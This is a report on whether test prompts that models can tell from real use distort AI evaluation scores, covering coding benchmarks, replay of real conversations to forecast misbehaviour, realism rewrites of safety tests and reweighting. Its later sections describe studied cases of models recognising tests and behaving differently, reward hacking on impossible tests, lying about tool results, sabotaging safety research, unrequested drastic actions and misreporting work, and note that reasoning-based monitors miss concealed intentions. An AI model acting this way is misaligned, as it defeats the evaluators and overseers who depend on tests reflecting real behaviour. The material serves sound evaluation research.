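| Desired behaviour (bug fixes) | 5% | 74% | 0.84 | −8.0 |
| Motivation (feature requests) | 9% | 96% | 0.94 | −3.4 |

The desired behaviour had the largest effect on the score, although tone and motivation both separate the sources better. Removing it from the report significantly lowered the solve rate of all four models. In further runs with two of the models, stating it helped regardless of what other information the report contained. By the formula above, its scarcity in real requests accounts for about 0.68 × 8.0 = 5.4 points of the score gap on bug fixes, while tone accounts for none.

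The evidence on the other features is less firm. None of the eight comparisons of style was significant, but with fewer than 200 tasks of each type, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. For DeepSeek V4 Pro on feature requests, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of style runs from −8.8 to +3.6 points. The result for motivation depends heavily on one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which lost 7.1 points. The other three lost 1.8 to 2.8 points, and none of those losses was significant.

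Kim and colleagues found that models scored 6.4 points lower overall on realistic requests, with an average loss of 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on feature requests. Each of the seven models lost between 10% and 16% of its original score. The shift that put MiMo V2.5 Pro ahead of Qwen3.7 Plus was 3.7 points (confidence interval 0.7 to 7.3), so it probably wasn't due to chance.

The 9.1-point loss is probably larger than the loss would be across SWE-bench as a whole. The researchers could only use problems that contained every kind of information, so all 192 original bug reports stated the desired behaviour. In the full benchmark, 26% of bug reports already lack that statement, so removing it can't lower the score on those problems.

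Some of the 8.0 points may also come from how the tests grade a fix. For tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the request included a list of requirements describing the behaviour that the automatic tests check. Removing the description of the desired behaviour from the request can remove details that no programmer could guess, and the tests then fail a sensible fix that a real developer might have accepted.

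The loss may also be smaller for stronger models that the study left out, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, if they more often infer the desired behaviour from the surrounding code. Because each agent received a single message, the results don't reflect sessions in which the agent can ask for missing information.

### Identical prompts with different answers

In RealSWE, tone made requests easy to separate but had little effect on the score. Conversely, a difference that doesn't appear in the prompts can affect the score, because a model may answer identical prompts differently when it has different information about the user. In *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste the same 13 prompts into their own accounts, and compared the answers with those the same two models gave through the developer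 interface, where a model has no memory of the user.

When asked to recommend five companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of answers through the developer interface but in 35% of answers in users' accounts. For Patagonia, the figures were 91% and 37%. Answers were more varied in users' accounts for all nine requests for recommendations and for two medical questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. A classifier that compared only the typed prompts would have a balanced accuracy of exactly 0.5, because the prompts were the same.

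More varied answers don't necessarily lower a score, and a request for company recommendations has no right answer. The researchers picked the two MMLU questions because the models' answers to them already varied, so those questions can't show how much a whole test score would change. The comparison also doesn't isolate memory, because a chat product has its own system prompt and settings too, which could have caused some of the difference.

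A further experiment comes closer to measuring a score gap. The researchers gave the models 514 MMLU questions on behalf of ten simulated users, adding either past conversations from WildChat or a short user profile as context. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, every score with this context was lower than every score without it. Scores also varied between simulated users by about as much as the 3.7 points that separated first and fifth place on a public leaderboard. The experiment is the same kind as RealSWE, except that the prompt stays fixed and the context changes. Both models are old and small by current standards, so the effect may differ in size today, but products still personalise their answers.

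### When realism and difficulty change together

A low score on a more realistic benchmark is weaker evidence than either experiment, because the tasks usually change along with the wording. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, built WildToolBench, a set of 256 conversations, each with four tasks, in which an assistant has to call software tools such as a weather service. They designed the conversations around three habits they found in real user logs: users combine several requests in one message, leave out information they gave earlier, and switch between tasks, questions and small talk. None of the 57 models completed more than 15% of the conversations without an error, and the paper calls the apparent progress on earlier benchmarks "spurious".

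That figure is low largely because one wrong task fails the whole conversation. The best model, an early reasoning version of Gemini 2.0, got 61% of individual tasks right. If its errors were independent, it would get all four tasks right in $0.61^4$, or about 14%, of conversations, which is close to the actual 14.5%. Scoring each task separately would give 61% for the same performance.

The researchers also chose the mix of tasks, including roughly equal numbers that need one tool, several tools, clarification from the user, or no tool. The best model was right on 95% of the tasks that needed no tool but on only 40% of those that needed several, so real traffic with a different mix would give a different average. Language models wrote the first drafts of the conversations, using real logs as examples, so the wording isn't that of real users.

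In one comparison within the benchmark, Yu and colleagues found that accuracy fell as users switched more often between types of task, by as much as 30 points for some models. But they note that tasks in such conversations are inherently harder, so the fall can't be attributed to switching alone. The results are good evidence that these models, the newest from 2025, had trouble with conversations of this kind, but they don't show how many points a score on an older benchmark would lose in real use.

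A controlled version would keep the correct tool calls the same and change only how the user asks for them. If a user who has been discussing Paris asks "and what about tomorrow?", a rewritten message could ask for tomorrow's weather in Paris. The difference in accuracy between the original and rewritten messages would be $d$ for omitted information. Counting how often real users and an older benchmark leave out such information would give the two shares needed to estimate how much the omissions contribute to the score gap.

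## Whether recognisable tests misreport how safely a model behaves

In the coding experiments, tone made test prompts easy to tell from real ones but had little effect on the score, so an evaluator could ignore it. Ignoring such a difference is riskier in a safety test. A made-up company name has no bearing on whether a model should leak a file, but a model that treats the name as a sign of a test may behave differently, in which case the name causes the score gap.

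For this to happen, the test has to contain a cue, the model has to pick it up while answering, and its behaviour has to change as a result. The evaluator also needs to know the direction of the change, or they can't say whether the test makes the model look too safe or too dangerous. The earlier formula for a single feature still applies, with recognition as the feature:

$$\text{test rate of misbehaviour} - \text{real rate} \approx (r_{\text{test}} - r_{\text{use}}) \times d,$$

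where $r_{\text{test}}$ and $r_{\text{use}}$ are the shares of test prompts and of traffic that the model takes to be tests, and $d$ is the change in the misbehaviour rate that this causes.

Suppose a model judges 90% of test prompts and 5% of real traffic to be tests. If that judgement lowers its rate of harmful replies by 10 percentage points, the test understates the rate in traffic by 8.5 points, and if it raises the rate by 10 points, the test overstates it by the same amount. If the judgement has no effect on the rate, it causes no gap. In all three cases, the model's guesses distinguish test prompts from traffic with a balanced accuracy of 0.925.

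There is plenty of evidence that tests contain cues that they are tests, but it is harder to show that a model uses them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model afterwards whether a transcript was a test doesn't reveal whether it recognised the test while answering.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues tried to avoid the problem with their replay method, in which a candidate model answers real ChatGPT messages in the context of the conversation so far. They sampled the messages uniformly from recent traffic. GPT-5 graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from harassment to lying about a tool's results, and the researchers used the share of bad replies as their forecast. After the release, the same graders measured the same behaviours in real traffic.

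The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It left out business accounts, the developer interface, the coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file. Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The researchers registered them before the release and revised them after it, but before seeing the real rates. They analysed the earlier releases retrospectively.

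Recognition was measured on replies that GPT-5.2 wrote in real traffic, replayed conversations and conventional tests. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and classified it as an evaluation or real use. Other monitors searched the model's reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test, and for reasoning about how it was being overseen or graded.

| Source of transcripts | Classified as an evaluation | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
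|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |

Two private OpenAI test sets had classification rates of 98.9% and 99.5%. The classifier relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from users trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork.

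Whether the model could recognise a test when asked was a poor guide to whether it mentioned the test unasked. The classifier flagged more than 99% of the transcripts in each of the 15 sets of scheming tests. In eight sets, the monitor found no mention of an alignment test in the model's reasoning, but in another, which gives the model a chance to sabotage safety research, it found one in 44% of transcripts.

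The researchers compared their forecasts with those from two simpler methods. One used "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed each behaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model.

Replay was better than the challenging prompts at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. For kinds of disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where they produced a failure rate of 0.0% for every model and so predicted no change. When smaller changes are included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16 of 27.

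Replay was no better overall than assuming unchanged rates. It came closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours in GPT-5.4, but its average error, on the measure the researchers had registered, wasn't lower (p = 0.66). It also came closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That is weaker support for replay than it seems, because nobody knows beforehand which behaviours will change, and assuming no change is bound to work badly for those that do.

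The accuracy of the forecasts varied greatly between behaviours. GPT-5.2 lied about tools in 65 of every 100,000 replies. Replay predicted a rate of 198 for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 207. For calculator hacking, the disguised use of the browser for arithmetic, GPT-5.2's rate was 11 per 100,000. Replay predicted that it would fall to 1.7 with GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of about three.

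The researchers also replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three models, as an outsider without access to OpenAI's logs might. Forecasts from these conversations were less accurate than those from recent ChatGPT traffic (an average error of 2.44-fold against 1.75-fold). But although the conversations came from other users, were two or three years old and were easy to tell from current traffic, the forecasts still correctly identified which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

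### What similar flag rates leave open

OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), describes replayed conversations as "potentially indistinguishable" from real use to the model. The nearly equal rates of 5.38% and 5.12% don't establish this, because the classifier's task was to separate tests from real use, not replays from real conversations. It might flag 5% of real conversations because they contain homework and 5% of replays because a tool result looks wrong. The rates would then match, even though a classifier that looked at tool results could tell replays from real conversations.

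The rates in the table, 5.12% and 5.38%, also differ slightly. With samples of 224,000 and 300,000, the difference is about four standard errors if the conversations are independent. Remarks about alignment tests were more than twice as common in real traffic as in replays. In an online discussion of the study by Williams and colleagues, one commenter suggested that this is because models become suspicious when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, which happens more in real use.

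A separate experiment made a more direct comparison, using 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A judge built on GPT-5.4 was given the start of a session and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated one in 11.6% of cases. That rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the model simulating the tools had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only network connections. This is good evidence of realism, but a trained classifier might still tell the two apart where a prompted judge can't. The researchers had also spent eight rounds tuning the simulator against this judge and strengthening the judge in turn.

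The study also doesn't show that lower recognition made the forecasts better. The challenging prompts came from real conversations too, and OpenAI says that tests drawn from real traffic don't look like tests. The challenging prompts probably forecast badly because they were chosen for being difficult. The tests that GPT-5.2 recognised almost every time, such as SWE-bench and the scheming sets, weren't used in the forecasts. Isolating the effect of recognition would require running the same conversations with and without a cue that they are tests.

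### Making tests more realistic

Three groups have come closer to that experiment by making tests look more like real use and measuring the effect on behaviour. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) rewrote 371 role-playing prompts in a conversational style. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, an Anthropic Fellows Program project, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the model that runs Petri's simulated tests real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to build its scenarios from. Ahlqvist and colleagues also used Petri, but had a copy of the tested model criticise each step of the simulation and choose the most realistic version.

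| Study | Tested model | Measure of realism, before and after | Misbehaviour on the more realistic tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Six models | Probe score, 0.056 to 0.073 | Deception down 25 points on average |
| Kissane and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Realism win rate, 4.6% to 32.8% | No significant change in reward hacking |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Realism win rate, 10% to 26% | More concerning behaviour |
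| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Realism win rate, 2% to 7% | More |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Realism win rate, 14% to 23% | More |
| | GPT-5.5 | Realism win rate, 1% to 6% | Less |

The results point in different directions, and in most of them something besides recognition changed.

The fall in deception is the largest effect and has the most obvious alternative explanation. In one of the original prompts, the model plays an employee who missed a deadline and wants to avoid blame, and a manager asks what went wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 blamed technical problems, as the role called for. In the rewritten version, a user describes the same situation in the first person and asks what to tell the manager, and Claude advised honesty. A model can lie when playing a role and give a user honest advice without recognising that one of the prompts is a test.

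The probe scores also make recognition an unlikely explanation for most of the change. Xiong and colleagues counted a prompt as resembling real use if it scored at least 0.103. Rewriting raised the share of such prompts only from 14.8% to 26.4%, yet Llama 3.3 70B's deception rate fell by 39 points. If recognition affected deception only when a prompt crossed that threshold, it could account for at most about 12 of those points. The probe might not measure recognition, since *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* warns that such probes can respond to layout, which the rewriting deliberately removed.

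The size of the effect is also uncertain. A NeurIPS abstract for *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* reports an average fall of 12.4% on the same number of prompts, presumably with different models or grading. In the longer version, the researchers conclude that benchmark scores are optimistic upper bounds on trustworthiness. Their data suggest that the scores understate it, because the models were more honest on the prompts that looked less like tests.

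Kissane and colleagues kept the task much more constant. In each of five scenarios, the model had to fix a program that came with a test it was impossible to pass, and was explicitly told not to edit the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often in the realistic version as in the original. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more, but the error bars were wide.

This is weak evidence that recognition doesn't matter. With 50 runs per condition and a cheating rate near one half, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 28 points. The judge could still identify the realistic versions about two-thirds of the time, and the researchers suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is at least 99% sure whether it is being tested.

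Their work also shows that a model can mistake real use for a test. When they compared real conversations, Sonnet 4.5 tended to pick the harmful ones from WildChat as tests. If a model is as likely to take a dangerous request for a test in real use as in an actual test, recognition causes no gap for that kind of request. The values of $r_{\text{test}}$ and $r_{\text{use}}$ should therefore come from similar requests, and the 5.38% for ordinary ChatGPT traffic may be much too low for harmful requests within it.

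In the study by Ahlqvist and colleagues, the more realistic scenarios were also longer, more gradual and less blatant. In the original versions, GPT-5.5's worst behaviour was mostly drastic action that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It did this when it found documented wrongdoing, received a blunt order to stand down and had no human to turn to. The realistic versions never combined those conditions, so GPT-5.5 had no occasion to act this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused harmful requests when the harm was explicit, but often went along when the same harm was part of routine work. Claude Opus 4.8 had more chances to misreport what it had done in the realistic versions because the tasks were longer.

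These differences matter for predicting real behaviour, since real requests also tend to be gradual and undramatic. They don't show what a model would do in the same scenario if it only stopped suspecting a test. Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite a study of Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave together reduced measured sabotage to nearly zero, but reducing the nudges also changed the task.

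### Changing recognition directly

Other experiments keep the task the same and change the model's reasoning or activations. Some support the worry that models behave better when they think they are being tested. According to Heidari and colleagues, Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning about being evaluated reduces covert actions, in which a model secretly breaks its instructions. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a similar result from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed activations associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more.

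In other studies, the effect is largely absent or reversed. Heidari and colleagues also cite Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), who inserted remarks about evaluation into the reasoning of open-weight models and found little effect on their answers. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes cases where pushing a model towards test awareness made it carry out a harmful task it had refused. Sometimes the model's reasoning treated the request as hypothetical, which would explain why it complied.

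The same cue can shift different models in opposite directions. In *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, a system prompt announced that safety researchers would review the response. Claude Opus 4.7's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by about 34 percentage points, while qwen3-235B's rose by 22. Neither model mentioned the evaluation in its reasoning. The announcement might also have made the requests seem authorised, so recognising the test may not fully explain these changes. Either way, applying the same correction to both models would make one of the two estimates worse.

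When researchers add a direction that represents "this is a test" to a model's activations, the model refuses more often, but not necessarily because it believes it is being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) notes that the direction may overlap with the one that represents refusal, so adding it could increase refusals directly.

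A model can still behave differently in tests when its reasoning contains no detectable remark about evaluation. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints (labels for the kind of data a variable holds) to Python code more often in tests than in use. They then regenerated the reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. A gap of 7 points in type-hint use remained in their main model, and one of 65 points in a smaller model. Because the models were trained to behave this way, the result shows that such an effect is possible but not how common it is.

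*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why recognising a test might make a model look worse. Researchers usually read a difference between monitored and unmonitored behaviour as scheming, in which the model hides its real goals to protect them. The paper proposes that the model may instead be giving safety researchers the interesting result it thinks they want. If so, a test could produce misbehaviour that ordinary users would never see.

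Their evidence is suggestive. Models told that they were serving real users still judged the interaction to be an evaluation 15% to 55% of the time, and more often when the text read as if a researcher had written it. They argue that a scheming model should behave well when it suspects a test, yet models in these conditions misbehave. This argument assumes that a scheming model always acts on its suspicion. Also, a model that suspects a test 15% of the time could be misbehaving in the other 85%, when it doesn't suspect one.

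Baek and colleagues also looked inside one model for features related to ratings and to getting caught. The rating features were more active when the model believed it was being monitored (0.07 against 0.04), and the features for getting caught barely changed (0.15 against 0.14). But the standard errors were 0.02 to 0.05, so the contrast could be noise. In another experiment, training models to be sycophantic made three of four significantly better at spotting researcher-style text, with little increase in misalignment. The researchers say their results don't rule out scheming.

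### A few inputs that a model recognises with certainty

Even an ideal replay could miss a model's worst behaviour. Averages such as balanced accuracy and the realism win rate can be close to chance while the model recognises a handful of inputs with certainty, and it may behave worst on those inputs. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a model with an internal switch that depends on features rare in tests and common in use. Testing such a model only through its inputs and outputs reveals little about its risk.

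If the features are common in use, the best possible classifier would find them and separability would be high, though a trained classifier might still miss them. If they are also rare in use, even the best classifier barely beats chance. Suppose one real conversation in 1,000 mentions a news event from after the model's release. Neither an earlier test nor a replay of earlier conversations can contain that event. If everything else matches, the best possible balanced accuracy is 0.5005. A model that did something harmful in every one of those conversations and behaved well in all others would get a perfect score on the test, but it would do harm 100,000 times in 100 million conversations.

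Overall accuracy can also hide recognition that is concentrated in a few test prompts. Suppose a test set contains 990 ordinary prompts that nobody could tell from real traffic and ten sabotage scenarios that the model always recognises. The best balanced accuracy a classifier could achieve is only 0.505, but all the evidence about sabotage comes from the ten recognised scenarios. Evaluators should therefore measure recognition separately for each kind of behaviour that matters.

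The reply is that average rates remain predictable, and that a developer can check the predictions after release. The objection concerns what a model might do in a few cases, so it gives no reason to expect a forecast of everyday misbehaviour, such as made-up facts in ordinary chats, to be far wrong. Any large error would show up in real traffic. If models behaved better in replays because they recognised them, forecasts of misbehaviour would tend to be too low. Of the 20 forecasts Williams and colleagues made for GPT-5.4, 12 were too low, seven were too high and one was exact to the published decimal place, a split that chance could easily produce. For disallowed content alone, eight were too low and two too high. That is more suggestive of recognition, though differences between the replay software and the real product could have the same effect.

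Checks after release also have limits. With about 700,000 conversations, Williams and colleagues could rule out only new kinds of misalignment that occur in more than roughly 3 cases in 100,000, assuming their audit catches anything that occurs ten times. OpenAI says replay can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The graders also rely on readable reasoning to detect some kinds of deception, so a model that concealed its intentions in its reasoning could escape both the forecast and the check. The measurements for GPT-5.4 covered the second and third weeks after its release, when people were already using it. A check at that stage lets a developer correct a bad forecast of how often a model makes things up, but it comes too late to prevent a catastrophic failure.

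## Deciding whether to accept, repair or replace the test set

After running the classifier, an evaluator can accept the test score, repair the test set by reweighting or rewriting its prompts, or replace it with one built from real traffic. The right choice depends first on what the score is for.

A stress test is expected to be easy to separate from ordinary traffic, and this needs no response. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Based on the words used, the harmful requests had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries. Kaur concludes that these sets don't represent ordinary traffic, but notes that they could still be close to real attacks. It is therefore more useful to compare a stress test with logged attacks, if the developer has any. If a classifier easily separates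 the two, attackers may be using methods that the test doesn't cover.

When separability is high, an evaluator estimating how often something happens in real use should find the main cues and measure their effect on the score before trusting the estimate. A buyer who just wants to rank two models needs to act only if the differences between test prompts and real traffic affect the models differently enough to reverse their ranking.

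### Why no single cut-off works

No single classifier accuracy can serve as a threshold above which every test set fails. Lu and colleagues report two cases in which the accuracies are almost equal but one gap is about 40 times the other. In their synthetic case, an accuracy of 53.1% accompanied a score gap of 6.3 percentage points. In their road tests, a classifier separated two periods with an accuracy of 53.4%, but the share of uncomfortable scenes differed by only 0.16 points (6.24% in one period and 6.08% in the other).

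The number also depends on the classifier, so a cut-off taken from somebody else's classifier has little meaning. When the researchers varied the type of classifier, its size, the amount of training data and the balance of the classes, the average accuracy ranged from 52.6% to 57.7% at telling weeks apart and from 64.1% to 70.9% at telling regions apart. Regions were easier to separate than weeks in every variation, so that comparison was robust to these choices.

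### Calibrating a local cut-off

An evaluator who has measured both the separability and the actual score gap in past cases can fit a line through the pairs and use it to set a cut-off. *Domain Divergences* (2020), a survey of this approach in language processing, cites an argument for predicting the drop in performance rather than the performance itself.

*To Annotate or Not?* (Elsahar and Gallé, 2019) tested the method on models that classify reviews as positive or negative. The study used 23 kinds of review, which gave 506 combinations of one kind for training and another for use. Always guessing the average drop in accuracy gave a mean error of 5.2 points. A line fitted to the accuracy of a classifier that separates the two kinds of review reduced the error to 2.5 points, or 2.2 points when the classifier was given the sentiment model's internal representation of each review instead of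 the text. Three labelled kinds of review were enough for acceptable predictions. The relation differed between sentiment models, so an evaluator should fit the line separately for each model or group of closely related models.

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, got a much worse result with image classifiers. They fitted their lines on artificially altered photographs, then predicted the drop on naturally different collections, such as sketches and video frames. Assuming no drop gave an average error of 23 points, and predictions from a separating classifier's AUROC were not significantly better. But the same measure worked well on new kinds of artificial alteration. The past cases probably have to resemble the new one, which would make a product's own history a better source of pairs than deliberately damaged prompts.

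Suppose an evaluator has six past test sets for the same product, all checked with the same classifier, and knows how far each overstated the score in use:

| Balanced accuracy | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score gap (points) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 9 |

If $b$ is the balanced accuracy, the best-fitting line is

$$\text{predicted gap} = 14.3 \times (2b - 1) - 0.7.$$

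The predicted gap reaches 5 points at a balanced accuracy of 0.70, but six scattered pairs leave a lot of uncertainty about the next case. The upper limit, which a new gap should stay under 95% of the time, reaches 5 points at an accuracy of about 0.58. Anyone who can tolerate a 5-point gap should therefore start to worry at 0.58, and can raise the cut-off as more pairs come in.

Collecting these pairs takes a lot of grading. Measuring a model's score on real traffic to within 2 points takes about 2,400 graded requests, and less precise measurements of the gap add scatter around the line. The relation can also change when a new model does better on the kind of prompt that used to cause the gap.

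A meaningless cue can ruin the calibration as well. Elsahar and Gallé added one tag to every review from the first source and a different tag to every review from the second. The tags were unrelated to sentiment, but they let the classifier separate every pair of sources perfectly, and its predictions were then no better than guessing the average. Predictions based on the sentiment model's confidence held up much better. Guillory and colleagues also found confidence more useful. The drop in a model's average confidence between the two collections predicted its accuracy with an error of 5 points. Using confidence is worth trying on a multiple-choice test, where a model gives each answer a probability, but a coding agent's finished program has no obvious equivalent to that probability.

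### How the vehicle study turned accuracy into a decision

The most complete worked example comes from the road tests by Lu and colleagues. They wanted to know whether a new version of some driving software was better than the old one, or had just met easier traffic. Their procedure starts with the classifier's held-out accuracy and takes the lower end of its confidence interval, to allow for sampling error. That figure determines what happens next:

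| Lower confidence limit on accuracy | Decision |
|---|---|
| Below 0.51 | Stop, because there is no difference worth pursuing |
| 0.51 to about 0.60 | Find where the samples differ and reweight |
| Above about 0.60 | Declare the samples too different for a local correction |

Scenes from different weeks, with an accuracy of 53.3%, fell in the middle band. Scenes from different regions, at 66.5%, were too different.

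To find where two weeks differed, the researchers averaged the classifier's output over each scene and its nearest neighbours. If a neighbourhood contains both weeks equally, the average should be about one half. They then looked at the scenes in neighbourhoods where it was significantly higher or lower. One week had more U-turns, another had more large vehicles cutting in, and roadworks had made the car slow down in one place. An evaluator could do the same with prompts and might find, say, a cluster of questions about a feature that launched after the test was written.

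They then gave the scenes in each of these neighbourhoods a weight equal to its share of the target sample divided by its share of the original sample, up to a cap. All other scenes kept a weight of 1. On the synthetic data, where the true value was 41.0%, this raised the estimate from 34.7% to 39.2% and cut the error from 6.3 to 1.8 percentage points.

The results on real roads are encouraging but weaker than they look. In one experiment, uncomfortable events occurred in 1.10% of scenes on the first day, 1.15% on the second and 1.18% on the third. Using the first day's rate to estimate the other two would have given errors of 4.2% and 6.5% of the true rate, and reweighting cut those errors to 0.6% and 1.0%. But with roughly 90,000 scenes a day, sampling error alone would typically make two days differ by about 0.05 percentage points. The original differences were 0.05 and 0.08 points, so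 they could have been chance. The corrected estimates were also closer than sampling error would normally allow, so some of their accuracy was probably luck.

The thresholds shouldn't be copied either. The lower one suits samples of about 20,000. On 400 held-out prompts, the same rule would stop at any accuracy below about 0.55, which is compatible with a total variation distance (TV) of 0.10 or more. The upper threshold marks where differences become too widespread to locate, and doesn't measure how large a score gap is tolerable. It would reject the test set in the earlier coding example, where the best balanced accuracy is 0.85, even though the difference is easy to correct because the test set and real traffic differ only in their mix of two known types, detailed reports and one-line complaints.

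### Turning the classifier's output into weights

Nobody can count how common an individual prompt is in traffic or in the test set, but a classifier can estimate the ratio of the two, which is the prompt's importance weight. Let $h(x)$ be the classifier's probability that prompt $x$ came from traffic, after training with equal weight on the two sources. Then

$$w(x) = \frac{h(x)}{1 - h(x)}, \qquad \text{reweighted score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

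where $s_i$ is the model's score on test prompt $i$. If the training data contained unequal numbers from the two sources and nobody corrected for this, each weight needs multiplying by $n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{traffic}}$.

For the coding example, the ideal classifier gives:

| Type | Share of test set | Share of traffic | Probability of "traffic" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, detailed report | 90% | 20% | 0.18 | 0.22 |
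| B, one-line complaint | 10% | 80% | 0.89 | 8 |

For the model that solves 90% of type A and 60% of type B, these weights correct the score from 87% to 66%, which is what it would score in traffic.

The cost is precision. The score now depends mainly on the few type B prompts, and the *effective sample size* shows how much information is left:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

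Suppose a test set has 900 prompts of type A and 100 of type B, and matching it to real traffic gives each type A prompt a weight of 0.22 and each type B prompt a weight of 8. The weights add up to about 1,000 and their squares to about 6,444, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 6,444, or about 155. Weighting raises the standard error of the score from 1.1 points to 3.8.

Reweighting is worthwhile only if the gap is large enough. Lu and colleagues prove that, with the correct weights and a large sample, reweighting gives a more accurate estimate when the square of the gap exceeds the variance that the weights add. Here the break-even gap is about 3.7 points, and the model above has a gap of 21 points, so reweighting is clearly worthwhile. For a model that does equally well on both types, it would only add noise.

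A classifier can also be very accurate and still produce terrible weights. A prompt with a probability of 0.99 gets a weight of 99, and one with a probability of 0.999 gets a weight of 999, but accuracy treats both the same. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) predicts a language model's score on a new coding benchmark from its results on an old one without such a classifier. It fits one statistical model to each set of prompts and divides the two probabilities the models give each prompt to get its weight. This assumes that the score depends only on the prompts, an assumption that fails if the tools or the grading also differ.

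### When the samples barely overlap

Reweighting can't add information about kinds of prompts that the test set hardly contains. Suppose only two of the 1,000 test prompts are one-line complaints, while traffic is still 80% complaints. Each of the two gets a weight of 400, and the effective sample size is about three. The estimate for most of the traffic then depends on whether the model solved two particular bugs. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) derives a formula for the uncertainty of scores weighted to match real use. The formula squares each weight, so one prompt with a weight of 400 counts as much as 160,000 prompts with a weight of 1.

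Capping the weights hides this problem without solving it. With a cap of 20, the two complaints would make up only 17% of the reweighted test. The model above would score about 85%, close to the original figure and far from the true 66%. The smaller standard error would make this wrong estimate look more trustworthy.

Reweighting can't make up for a kind of request that is missing from the test set altogether. In the earlier example, the test set had no reviewing requests, which made up 20% of traffic. Reweighting could correct the proportions of the other kinds, but if the model then scored 80% on them, its score on all traffic could be anything from 64% to 84%, depending on how it handles reviewing. For this reason, Lu and colleagues exclude neighbourhoods with too few scenes from either source. An evaluator should do the same with prompts, report the share of traffic left out, and write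 new test prompts for it.

A classifier that relies on a trivial cue makes test prompts and real traffic seem not to overlap when they do. If every test prompt ends with a line break and no real one does, the estimated weights are all close to zero, even if the requests are otherwise identical. The classifier that produces the weights should therefore use only features that could plausibly affect the score, such as the type of task and the information in the request.

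### Rewriting and filtering

When the wording or simulated environment differs from real use, the evaluator can change the test prompts, but must first decide which differences to remove. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) applies Souly and colleagues' distinction between recognition of a test caused by the task and by the environment. The researchers kept cues that the task requires, such as unusual authority, sensitive information or contradictory goals, because removing them would change what the test measures. They tried to remove avoidable cues, such as obviously planted bait or a user who behaves implausibly.

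Petri began at Anthropic and is now a collaboration between Meridian Labs and the red team of the UK AI Security Institute, according to Meridian's *Inspect Petri*. Version 2.0 added a *realism classifier*, a language model that checks each step of the simulation before the tested model sees it. If a step looks implausible, the simulator has to rewrite it. Anthropic's researchers also revised the scenarios by hand, adding specific names and places, removing phrases that implied nobody was watching, and moving the opportunities for bad behaviour to later in the conversation.

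On Claude models, the two changes together reduced remarks about being tested by a median of 47.3%. The classifier alone reduced them by 37.2%, and the revised scenarios alone by 21.7%. These figures cover only what the models write, and Anthropic had no firm evidence about recognition that doesn't appear in the text.

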